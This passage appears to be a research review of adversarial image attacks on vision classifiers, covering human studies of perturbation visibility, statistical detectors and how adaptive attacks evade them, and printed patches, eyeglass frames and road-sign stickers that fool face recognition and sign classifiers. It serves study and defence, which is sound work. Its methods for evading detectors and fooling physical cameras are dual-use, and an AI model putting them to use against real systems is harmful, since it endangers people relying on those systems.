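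On CIFAR-10, a perceptually trained network had 64.5% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on stAdv itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that perceptual training had covered a wider range of changes. When they doubled the size of the warps in the stAdv training, accuracy under stAdv rose to 76.1%, so at least part of the original gap came from the strength of the training examples.

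### What viewers noticed

To test whether LPIPS matches human judgment, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs of images through Mechanical Turk. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. They called identical images different 4.1% of the time. The table shows how often they called attacked pairs different at two of the three sizes tested. It also gives the attacks' success rates, in per cent, against classifiers trained on the same kind of attack.

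| Attack | Called different, medium | Success, medium | Called different, large | Success, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (4/255, 8/255) | 11 | 44.3 | 39 | 55.7 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 59.0 | 51 | 88.5 |
| JPEG wave strengths | 16 | 25.2 | 51 | 44.0 |
| stAdv | 17 | 34.7 | 37 | 55.4 |
| Recolouring | 42 | 30.8 | 75 | 71.1 |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.5, 1) | 9 | 68.6 | 25 | 91.8 |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.5, 1) | 27 | 98.4 | 45 | 100.0 |

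These figures give little evidence that coherent changes succeed more often than other changes of the same visibility. At the large size, viewers noticed warps and ℓ∞ perturbations about equally often, and the two attacks had almost the same success rate. Recolouring was the easiest to notice at every size. Laidlaw and colleagues found that ℓ2 attacks were the strongest for a given visibility among the five attacks that did not use LPIPS. However, the comparison depends on how well each classifier had learned to resist its own attack.

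When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, its average for each attack and size correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of pairs that viewers called different. But attacks with the same LPIPS limit were not equally visible. At a limit of 0.5, viewers called 27% of LPA pairs different and only 9% of PPGD pairs, perhaps because PPGD's changes stayed further below the limit.

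In this study, participants could compare each image with its original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether images looked unmodified when shown without the original. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of six attention checks.

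Fazlija and colleagues also used a more suitable statistical test than earlier studies. It required evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked images lay within 0.2 points of each other. Merely failing to find a difference does not show that the images look alike, because the study may have been too small to detect one. They tested six attacks, each against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained for ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255.

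| Attack | Type of change | Success rate (%) | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Uniform hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolouring by a colourisation network | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Realistic colours for each image region | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
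| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the six attacks passed. AdvPP had the smallest gap between the ratings, at 1.1 points, which is still more than five times the permitted difference. Viewers gave Natural Color Fool the lowest rating even though it takes its colours from a database of real scenes, so using plausible colours for each region does not guarantee a plausible picture.

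The study's design probably made the attacks more noticeable than they would be in everyday use. The attacks targeted a robust model, which requires larger changes to the image. Participants had also just seen examples of modified images and knew to look for them, unlike someone scrolling through photographs. Even so, attentive viewers could usually identify modified images without seeing the originals, although the papers that introduced these attacks had presented them as hard to notice.

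Automated scores agreed poorly with viewers' judgements. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures of image quality and similarity to real photographs into one ranking, which put Natural Color Fool first and was almost the reverse of the viewers' ranking. They also tested 15 measures that compare an attacked image with its original. The best of these, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with viewers' ratings of individual images, and the correlation was close to zero for three attacks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, gave negative ratings to at least 88% of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP.

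The correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS looks very different, but it compares averages over attacks that ranged from faint to obvious, and almost any reasonable measure will do fairly well on that task. Predicting which individual image a viewer will find suspicious is much harder, and Fazlija and colleagues' viewers were also answering a different question. A lower perceptual score is reasonable evidence that one setting of an attack is less visible than a much stronger setting of the same attack. It is weak evidence for ranking different attacks, particularly when one of them optimises the score directly. A claim that people will not notice a perturbation has to be tested on viewers, with the threshold set from their responses.

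### Attacks judged by scores alone

DASH, the attack by Nafi and colleagues, shows why this matters. It runs ten existing attacks, such as PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and takes a weighted average of their results. It then feeds that average into another round, usually for three rounds. Training chooses the weights by minimising

1.3 · f_y(x̃) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x̃))

where f_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. SSIM is therefore part of the objective, and there is no fixed limit on it.

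DASH and the Carlini and Wagner attack both succeeded on all images against one adversarially trained network for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, when it had no further defences. DASH still succeeded on at least 99.3% of images after each of four preprocessing or purification defences, while the Carlini and Wagner attack's success rate fell to 87.7% after JPEG compression and 57.7% after a purifying network. The average SSIM was 0.944 for both attacks, so by that measure they altered the images equally.

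Nafi and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with its margin set to zero, stops once the model's answer is wrong, while DASH keeps lowering the correct class's score. This supports the earlier suggestion that the image-guided attack had trouble with a bilateral filter because its perturbations stopped right at the decision boundary. DASH has no penalty on roughness, yet it survived JPEG compression and total variation minimisation. Evidently, an attack can get through filters by pushing further past the boundary, even if its perturbations aren't spatially coherent.

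DASH's success also depends on the size of the change. With one round, it succeeded 52% of the time on average, with an SSIM of 0.985. With two rounds, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, with an SSIM of 0.946. Nafi and colleagues credit the extra round with helping the search escape poor solutions, but it also allowed a larger perturbation. Each ℓ∞ attack inside DASH has a limit of 7/255, and if every round measures that limit from its own starting image, three rounds could change a pixel by 21/255. Nafi and colleagues did not show the images to viewers, so nobody has checked whether changes to these images are hard to see at an SSIM of 0.944.

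In the most recent work on the shape of perturbations, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks limited by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Such attacks tend to make a few drastic changes. With a budget of 20 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change 20 values from black to white. Shirian and colleagues kept the budget but also capped the change to each value. With a cap of 4/255, an attacker who uses the whole budget must spread it over at least 1,275 values.

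Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of at most 32/255 on the change to any value preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate and reduced the largest change by a median of 80%. The cap had to be applied throughout the search. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded about 92% of the time when this was done, but only 3.8% of the time when the finished attack was clipped to the cap. Results were less predictable on adversarially trained models, and for one type the main attack lost too much success under every cap tested.

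On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 reduced one attack's success against ResNet-50 from 89% to 85%. The attack's median LPIPS fell by 68%, and its median DISTS, another learned measure that compares structure and texture, fell by 62%. For a second attack at 8/255, median LPIPS fell by 38% and median DISTS by 33%. Shirian and colleagues ran no human study and say these reductions do not establish that people would fail to notice the changes.

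Their measures of concentration also do not capture spatial coherence. One is the effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which rises as the attacker spreads the same total change over more values. Shuffling the changed values to random places in the image would not alter this number, the ℓ1 norm or the largest change, so a capped perturbation can be a smooth patch or thousands of scattered specks.

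## Statistical detection of perturbed images, 2017 to 2026

Many researchers expected detecting a perturbation to be easier than resisting or removing it, because a detector has to flag the image but not recover its correct class. A warning can also be useful by itself. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it receives a suspicious image.

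### Scoring a detector

Most detectors reduce an image to one number and flag the image if that number is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Defenders have plenty of clean images, so they usually fix the false-positive rate first. For a rate of 5%, they set the threshold at the value that 5% of clean images exceed, then measure the true-positive rate.

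Attacks are rare in most settings, so even a false-positive rate of 5% can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are attacked, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 80%. It flags 800 attacked images and 5% of the 999,000 clean ones, which is 49,950 false alarms. About one in 63 flagged images is an attack. With a false-positive rate of 1% and the same true-positive rate, there would still be 9,990 false alarms.

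Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ask researchers to report at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. They warn that accuracy alone is nearly meaningless for a detector. On a test set that is half attacked, a detector that flags 20% of attacked images and no clean ones has an accuracy of 60%, the same as one that flags every attacked image and 80% of the clean ones.

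They also test against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one with full access to it, and one who knows only its type and training method and so has to attack a copy.

### Comparing answers before and after a filter

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, turns the filters of the early preprocessing defences into a detector. If a filter removes a perturbation, the classifier's answer should change, whereas a clean photograph should get much the same answer with and without the filter. The detector computes

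score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

where g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes, and x_squeezed is the filtered image. The score is the sum of the absolute differences, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", and the filtered version gets 20% and 80%. The score is then 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector applies several filters and keeps the largest score.

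For ImageNet, the filters were rounding to 5 bits, a 2×2 median filter, and non-local means, which averages each small patch with similar patches nearby. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 1.21 to give a false-positive rate of at most 5% on the training images, but the rate on the test images was 8.3%. The detector flagged 86% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 85% at a false-positive rate of 4.9%, and 62% at a stricter rate of 1.3%.

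The detection rates behind these averages varied widely by attack. On ImageNet the detector flagged between 91% and 100% of the images from each version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 43% of those from the fast gradient sign method and 64% of those from its iterative version. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 21% and 55% for the same two methods. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the detector did worse on these two attacks, which are older and simpler. They suspect that the perturbations were too large for the filters, which work best on small ones.

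That explanation fits how the score works. If the wrong answer survives the filter, the two lists of probabilities agree and the score is low, whether the perturbation survived because it was large or because it was smooth. The low-frequency attack by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker usually survived a median filter, so it would probably often evade this detector too. None of the eleven attacks Xu and colleagues tested was designed to be smooth, so their results do not settle this.

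Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the feature squeezing detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 just by running existing attacks at stronger settings. The resulting images had little visible distortion.

An attacker can also target the score directly. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) added the difference between the two lists of probabilities to the quantity that Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises, so that the attack searched for images that get the same wrong answer with and without the filters. Xu and colleagues report that this attack succeeded every time. When they ran it on MNIST against their own detector, which had a much lower threshold, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer would do, and on 24 to 44% when the attacker needed a particular one.

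Xu and colleagues object that many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable. When they clipped the perturbations to a maximum change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. But clipping a finished perturbation is a weak test. Shirian and colleagues' results later showed that an attack that obeys the limit throughout its search can do far better.

When Xu and colleagues drew the rounding cutoff at random, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, with even larger perturbations.

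### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used their own iterative attack, first ignoring the detector and then trying to evade it as well. The table shows five of the ten. Distortion is the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and the arrow shows how it changed when the attacker also had to evade the detector.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who targets it |
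|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Flags 98.5% on MNIST | Fails; distortion 2.05 → 2.26 |
| A second network reading the classifier's inner layers | Flags 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Fails; distortion 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Closeness to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Fails on MNIST; distortion 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the network | Flags 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeed; distortion on MNIST 2.05 → 3.68 |
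| A 3×3 averaging blur | Corrects 80% of the weakest successful attacks | Fails; no increase in distortion |

The second detector had flagged 99% of images from simpler attacks. It flagged only 81% of images from a better attack, with many false alarms, even though that attack was not designed to evade it.

To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one classifier with an additional class, "adversarial". For N ordinary classes, the combined scores are

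G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Here Z_F holds the classifier's scores and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. G outputs the additional class, "adversarial", when Z_D is positive and keeps the classifier's answer when it is negative. The attacker can then run an ordinary attack on G, targeting any wrong class except "adversarial".

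This did not work at first against the detector that compares randomly thinned copies of the network. The detector still flagged 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the scale of the detector's output, which gave the optimiser poor gradients. They replaced the objective with an average over many fixed copies of the network, and 98% of attacks then succeeded. A defender who had stopped after the first attempt could have concluded that the detector resists adaptive attacks. The detector was still the best of the ten. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to use about five times as much distortion, though the changes remained invisible.

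Two of the detectors concern spatial structure, and the simpler one uses a blur. An attacker who ignored the blur needed three times as much distortion to keep the wrong answer after blurring, while one who computed gradients through the blur needed no more than before.

The other detector uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among the training images each accounts for. The leading patterns tend to be broad and smooth, and the last ones faint and fine. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST but traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the original images. An ordinary attack changes these pixels slightly, and the last patterns consist mostly of them. On CIFAR-10, where the images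 have no such border, they detected no difference. They also got past the detector on MNIST by allowing the attack to change only the leading patterns. Much as with the low-frequency masks, the attack still found adversarial examples in a smaller search space.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. They found that a general test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution failed to tell adversarial images from clean ones, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and argued that statistical tests would not succeed without significant changes. Specialised tests have since done much better against attackers who are unaware of them.

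### A link between detecting and classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to distrust strong claims about detectors. The result concerns classifiers that may refuse to answer. Such a classifier is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct class or refuses. Tramèr proved that it can be used to build a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2.

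The construction is short. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂.

1. Give x̂ to the detector. If it returns a class, use that class.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the class of that image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an image or classifies it correctly. Since it accepted x′, the class is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

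A similar argument shows that, conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, although this detector refuses more clean images. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from a factor of two in distance and the computation needed for the search. The search is impractical because it runs over every image in a region with as many dimensions as there are pixel values.

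Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors. For each one, he calculated the robust accuracy that a classifier could reach at ε/2 if the claim were true, and compared it with the best classifier of the time at that distance. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. The results for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

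Most of those detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would break them, and such attacks had already broken several. Certified defences, whose figures are proven, show no such gap. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem turns each of the 12 claims into a claim about a classifier that is far too slow to run. This does not prove any of them false, because nobody has shown that unlimited computing time is useless for robustness. Tramèr argues that it probably does not help much, since the evidence points to a shortage of training data as the main obstacle and the construction needs no extra data. The theorem also does not apply to a detector that only flags most images from one particular attack. Robustness here means coping with every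 perturbation within ε, and a detector can be excellent against current attacks while being far from robust in this sense.

Tramèr's theorem covers smooth perturbations, because its proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. One can define the distance between two images as the larger of ‖δ‖∞/ε and TV(δ)/T, where δ is their difference, TV is total variation, and ε and T are chosen limits. The images within distance 1 are then those an attacker can reach with a small, smooth perturbation. A detector robust to all of these would give a classifier robust to perturbations half as large with half the total variation. So the theorem gives no reason to expect smooth perturbations to be easier or harder to detect than noisy ones, relative to how hard they are to classify correctly. It does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size breaks the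 triangle inequality.

### Tools for finding hidden messages

Steganography is hiding a message in an image by changing pixel values slightly, usually by one grey level, and steganalysis is detecting such messages. Someone hiding a message faces much the same problem as an attacker trying to evade a detector. Bonnet and colleagues applied tools from both fields to adversarial images.

They trained three detectors on about 15,700 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs. Two used tens of thousands of hand-designed statistics, the first computed from brightness alone and the second, called SCRMQ1, from colour. The third was SRNet, a neural network for steganalysis. Such networks avoid the pooling layers of ordinary classifiers, which would discard faint, fine signals. All the attacked training images were made with the fast gradient sign method against the EfficientNet classifier.

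SRNet flagged 93.5% of new images from that attack at a false-positive rate of 5%, and between 93.3% and 94.8% of images from three attacks it had not been trained on. The PGD perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 84 grey levels, compared with 286 for the fast gradient attack. Changing 7,056 of the 150,528 pixel values by one level each would give a norm of 84. PGD fooled the classifier on 88% of images, but only 5.9% fooled both the classifier and SRNet. These results are far better than one would expect from Carlini and Wagner's survey, at least when the attacker takes no account of the detector.

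Bonnet and colleagues then studied how an attacker could use rounding to make a perturbation harder to detect. An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, but an image file stores whole numbers, so the attacker has to round. In their method, each pixel can take one of d whole-number changes close to the attack's original change, where d is 2 or 4. Each possible change has a score that estimates how much it would help a detector. Among the combinations of changes that still make the classifier give the wrong answer, the method picks the one with the lowest total score. They compared three ways of setting the scores.

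- HILL runs a filter over the photograph that responds to fine detail, and makes changes expensive where the response is weak. A change in clear sky costs much more than one in foliage.
- MiPod estimates the natural variance σ² of the noise at each pixel and sets the cost of a change ℓ at ℓ²/σ². Changing a pixel by one level costs 4 if the variance is 0.25, and 0.04 if it is 25.
- GINA starts from costs of the MiPod type but processes the image in 12 interleaved sets of pixels, four for each colour channel. Before each set, it looks up the changes already made nearby, in position or colour. If a pixel's change has the same sign as the average of those changes, GINA divides its cost by nine.

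When the cost of changing a pixel by ℓ levels is ℓ²/σ², where σ² is the pixel's variance, the best change is λgσ²/2, rounded to the nearest allowed whole number. The term g measures how much brightening the pixel helps the attack, and λ is the weight on keeping the wrong answer. If λg = 0.5, a pixel in foliage with a variance of 8 changes by 2 levels, while a pixel in a smoother area with a variance of 0.5 would change by 0.125, which rounds to zero. But if GINA has already brightened the second pixel's neighbours, it divides the cost by nine, which raises the best change to 1.125, so the pixel is brightened by one level too. GINA therefore spreads matching changes into areas that MiPod would leave unchanged, which helps to explain why its perturbations are larger.

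A perturbation is harder to detect when it changes neighbouring pixels in the same way, because many detectors rely on differences between nearby pixels. For example, if three adjacent pixels have the values 100, 101 and 103, the differences are 1 and 2. Raising all three values by one does not change these differences. Raising the first and third by one and lowering the second by one gives 101, 100 and 104, with differences of −1 and 4, an irregularity rarely found in smooth parts of a photograph.

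The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 5%. All the attacks start from PGD. The last column is for a version of EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples. The choice of cost hardly affected the classifier's error rate, which was about 88% for the ordinary version and 72% for the adversarially trained one.

| Rounding | d | ℓ2 norm | Flagged by SCRMQ1 (%) | Flagged by SRNet (%) | SRNet, adversarially trained classifier (%) |
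|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distortion | 2 | 84 | 81.2 | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| HILL | 2 | 93 | 74.8 | 86.1 | 77.6 |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 72.4 | 85.5 | 72.3 |
| MiPod | 2 | 100 | 74.9 | 84.0 | 76.1 |
| MiPod | 4 | 114 | 72 | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| GINA | 2 | 168 | 5.4 | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| GINA | 4 | 232 | 3.8 | 20.7 | 14.2 |

HILL and MiPod hide changes in texture, and at d = 2 this lowers SRNet's rate by only 7 to 9 percentage points. Going from MiPod to GINA lowers it by another 40 points at d = 2, and by 62 at d = 4. SCRMQ1 flags GINA's images about as often as it flags clean ones. With GINA at d = 4, 69.9% of images fool both the classifier and SRNet, compared with 15% for MiPod and 5.9% for plain rounding. (Bonnet and colleagues' text gives the 69.9% for d = 2, but their table implies about 49% there.)

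Size cannot explain the gain, because GINA's perturbations are about twice as large as MiPod's at d = 4, and a larger change should, if anything, be easier to detect. The smooth perturbations in the tests of SmoothFool were also larger, but there the extra size would have helped them get past the defences. The comparison of GINA with MiPod is therefore some of the better evidence that coherence itself can defeat a defence.

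The evidence from GINA is limited because the method makes changes agree across colour channels as well as between neighbouring pixels, and nobody ran a version that did only one of these. Agreement between channels may account for a good part of the effect, since SCRMQ1, which works on colour, lost almost all of its power.

The more serious weakness is the training data. All the detectors had been trained on fast gradient images, in which neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions. A detector trained on GINA's images might learn to recognise them, but Bonnet and colleagues left retraining to future work. Their figures therefore show that coherent changes evade detectors that were not trained on them. If retraining works, the attacker's advantage is only temporary. The related paper *Forensics Through Stega Glasses* also calls steganographic perturbations an effective way to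 counter forensic detectors, but describes them more modestly as "less statistically detectable".

Perturbations against the adversarially trained classifier were larger than those against the ordinary one, yet SRNet flagged fewer of them in every row (last column of the table). Yin and colleagues had found that perturbations against adversarially trained networks shift towards low frequencies, which might be why a detector trained on noisier perturbations missed more of them.

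GINA's changes are similar only over a pixel or two, so its perturbations are not low-frequency in the way SmoothFool's are. Zhang and colleagues' image-guided smoothing is perhaps closer to GINA, since it also makes neighbouring changes similar in flat areas, but Bonnet and colleagues did not test it.

### Detectors that assume noise

*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) states that low-frequency perturbations have made detectors built to find high-frequency traces inaccurate and insecure. Its own detector covers a wider range of patterns. It describes an image with Krawtchouk polynomials, a family of wave-like patterns in which one setting controls how fast a pattern oscillates and another controls where in the image it is concentrated. These patterns are a compromise between cosine waves, which separate frequencies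 well but give little information about position because they extend over the whole image, and wavelets, which have the opposite bias. The detector measures how strongly many of the Krawtchouk patterns are present, and a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked images uses the measurements to decide whether the image has been attacked.

The Krawtchouk detector uses a secret key to choose which patterns it examines. The key is meant to stop an attacker from learning the patterns and shifting the perturbation into others that the detector ignores. Feature squeezing used random cutoffs for a similar purpose, but an attacker who optimised against several cutoffs at once recovered much of the lost success. The same approach should be harder against the Krawtchouk detector, which has many more possible settings. A key offers less protection against a perturbation that resembles natural image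 content in all the patterns.

The design rests on the conjectures that adversarial perturbations distribute their energy differently from photographs, both over frequencies and over the image. Wang, Qi and colleagues say these two conjectures are widely accepted but lack serious proof. The reason given for both is that a typical attack has no term that controls the distribution. That was true of the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but not of the attacks designed for coherence. Low-frequency masks and SmoothFool's blur control the frequencies directly, the Shadow Attack penalises total variation, and image-guided smoothing ties the perturbation to the shapes in the photograph.

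This removes the stated reason for expecting a difference, though a difference may still exist. A soft tint that continues across the outline of a bird is smooth, but a real photograph would rarely contain one, and a detector trained on such tints might learn to recognise them. Wang, Qi and colleagues report competitive results against a variety of attacks, but results against attacks that don't control their frequencies cannot show how well the detector would perform against attacks that do.

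Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, relies on noise more openly. The detector needs no training and no access to the classifier. It computes

T(x) = gradient energy of x / sum of squared pixel values

where the gradient energy is, roughly, the sum of squared differences between adjacent pixels. "Mimetic" refers to the numerical scheme for computing the differences, which is as accurate at the border of the image as inside it. A photograph has most of its gradient energy at the edges of objects, while noise adds some everywhere, so T should rise under attack.

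Corbino tested this on a single photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255. With the simplest version of the scheme, a fast gradient perturbation multiplied T by 4.1 and PGD multiplied it by 1.9. With the most elaborate version, the factors were 5.0 and 2.2. As a control, Corbino added a smooth wave with two cycles across the picture and the same maximum change. T stayed within 1% of its clean value.

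The size of this difference follows from the definition. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the squared difference between neighbouring changes averages 2ε². For the smooth wave on this 227-pixel image, it averages about 0.0008ε², roughly 2,600 times less. Corbino presents the control as proof that the detector responds to frequency and not to amplitude. The control does prove this, but it also shows that the detector barely responds to a perturbation of this kind.

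The wave was not an attack, and nothing suggests that it changed the classifier's prediction. A realistic smooth attack would contain somewhat faster variations. Guo, Frank and Weinberger searched among the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and a random mixture of these has about a fortieth of the gradient energy of random noise with the same ℓ2 norm. If the fast gradient perturbation, which raised T by 309%, behaves roughly like random noise, such a mixture with the same ℓ2 norm would raise T by about 8%.

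An increase of 8% would be impossible to detect, because clean photographs differ from one another by far more. A picture of gravel, for example, has much more fine detail for its brightness than a picture of peppers. Even the doubling of T under PGD, an ordinary attack, may well be within the normal range for clean images. Corbino explains how to set a threshold from a collection of clean images but used only one photograph, so could not measure a false-positive rate.

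Corbino also concedes that an attacker who knows about the detector could keep T close to its clean value by accepting a lower success rate or using a larger budget, but did not test how much lower or larger these would be. An attacker with access to the classifier would need to change the attack only slightly, because T has a simple gradient and can be added directly to the objective. The drop in success rate or increase in budget would probably often be small, since Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's low-frequency attack did almost as well as the unrestricted one at the same budget when the classifier had no filter in front of it.

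## Patches and printed patterns that are smooth or look natural, 2016 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far alter image files. Someone who wants to fool a camera in a street or an office usually cannot access the file, so they have to print a pattern and put it in front of the lens. Printing and photographing the pattern inevitably loses fine detail and shifts colours, so designers of printed attacks were already penalising roughness in 2016, two years before the low-frequency attacks on JPEG compression and rounding.

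### Eyeglass frames and what a printer can reproduce

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks. When they could change every pixel of the face in an image file, the attack succeeded every time and changed each pixel by an average of only 1.7 grey levels. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, so such a faint perturbation was unlikely to survive printing.

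They therefore confined the perturbation to the front of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. To make one pair of frames work in many photographs of the wearer, the attack minimises

Σₓ J(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where x runs over a set of photographs of the wearer, r is the perturbation, and J is the loss for the person the wearer wants to impersonate. A wearer who only wants to avoid recognition instead raises the loss for their own identity. Because glasses move on a face, the attack also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees at each step.

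TV is a form of total variation:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Sharif and colleagues favoured smooth patterns for two reasons. Colour changes gradually within most small areas of a photograph, so a smooth pattern looks more like an ordinary object. Cameras also record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels inaccurately.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. The team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours in the photograph to 30. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from all 30, so a pixel that matches any of those colours scores zero. If the only printable colours were two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.2 would score 0 and a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

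Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. Each avoided recognition by two networks in at least 80% of photographs, although one of them needed larger frames for one network. Four of six attempts to impersonate a specific person succeeded in 88 to 100% of photographs, and the other two succeeded in only about 16%. The team took all the photographs at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows.

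Frames designed with a smoothness term can evidently work when printed, but the experiment does not show that they needed the term. The team reports no printed frames made without it. They also tried few values of κ₁ and κ₂, because computing one attack could take more than four hours. The smoothness term still became standard, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists seven later studies that adopted it.

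### Stickers, and a patch for any scene

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, kept the printability term but had no smoothness term. Their attack on road signs used a mask to provide the spatial structure. They first let the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes, to find the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed a mask over those areas and recomputed the perturbation inside it. They shaped the mask like graffiti or abstract art, on the theory that people expect vandalism on signs and ignore it.

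A few black and white stickers made a classifier of US signs label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions tested, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. In video from a moving car, the stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A printed poster that covered the whole sign with a much subtler pattern succeeded 100% of the time in both tests. So a pattern could survive printing without bold, blocky shapes, at least against this classifier, which had only 17 classes. In these tests, the sign was cropped out of each image by hand. With roughly random crops, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time.

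Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the printability term too. They wanted one patch that would work in any scene, and chose the patch p that maximises

E[ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after a random rotation and rescaling t, and E averages over photographs, locations and transformations. When Brown and colleagues put the printed patch on a table next to a banana, the classifier's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The patch also worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. They suggest that a classifier has to pick the most salient object in a scene, and that the patch is more salient to it than any real object.

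Their objective has no smoothness term, but it probably still discourages very fine detail. Shrinking a patch averages neighbouring pixels, so detail that disappears at small sizes contributes little to the score. The lack of a printability term may have mattered more. When the team tested the printed patch on a phone app they had not used to design it, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture, and they mention printability as a possible reason. They also made versions that resembled a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, which kept much of their effectiveness.

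### Stop signs that survived filtering

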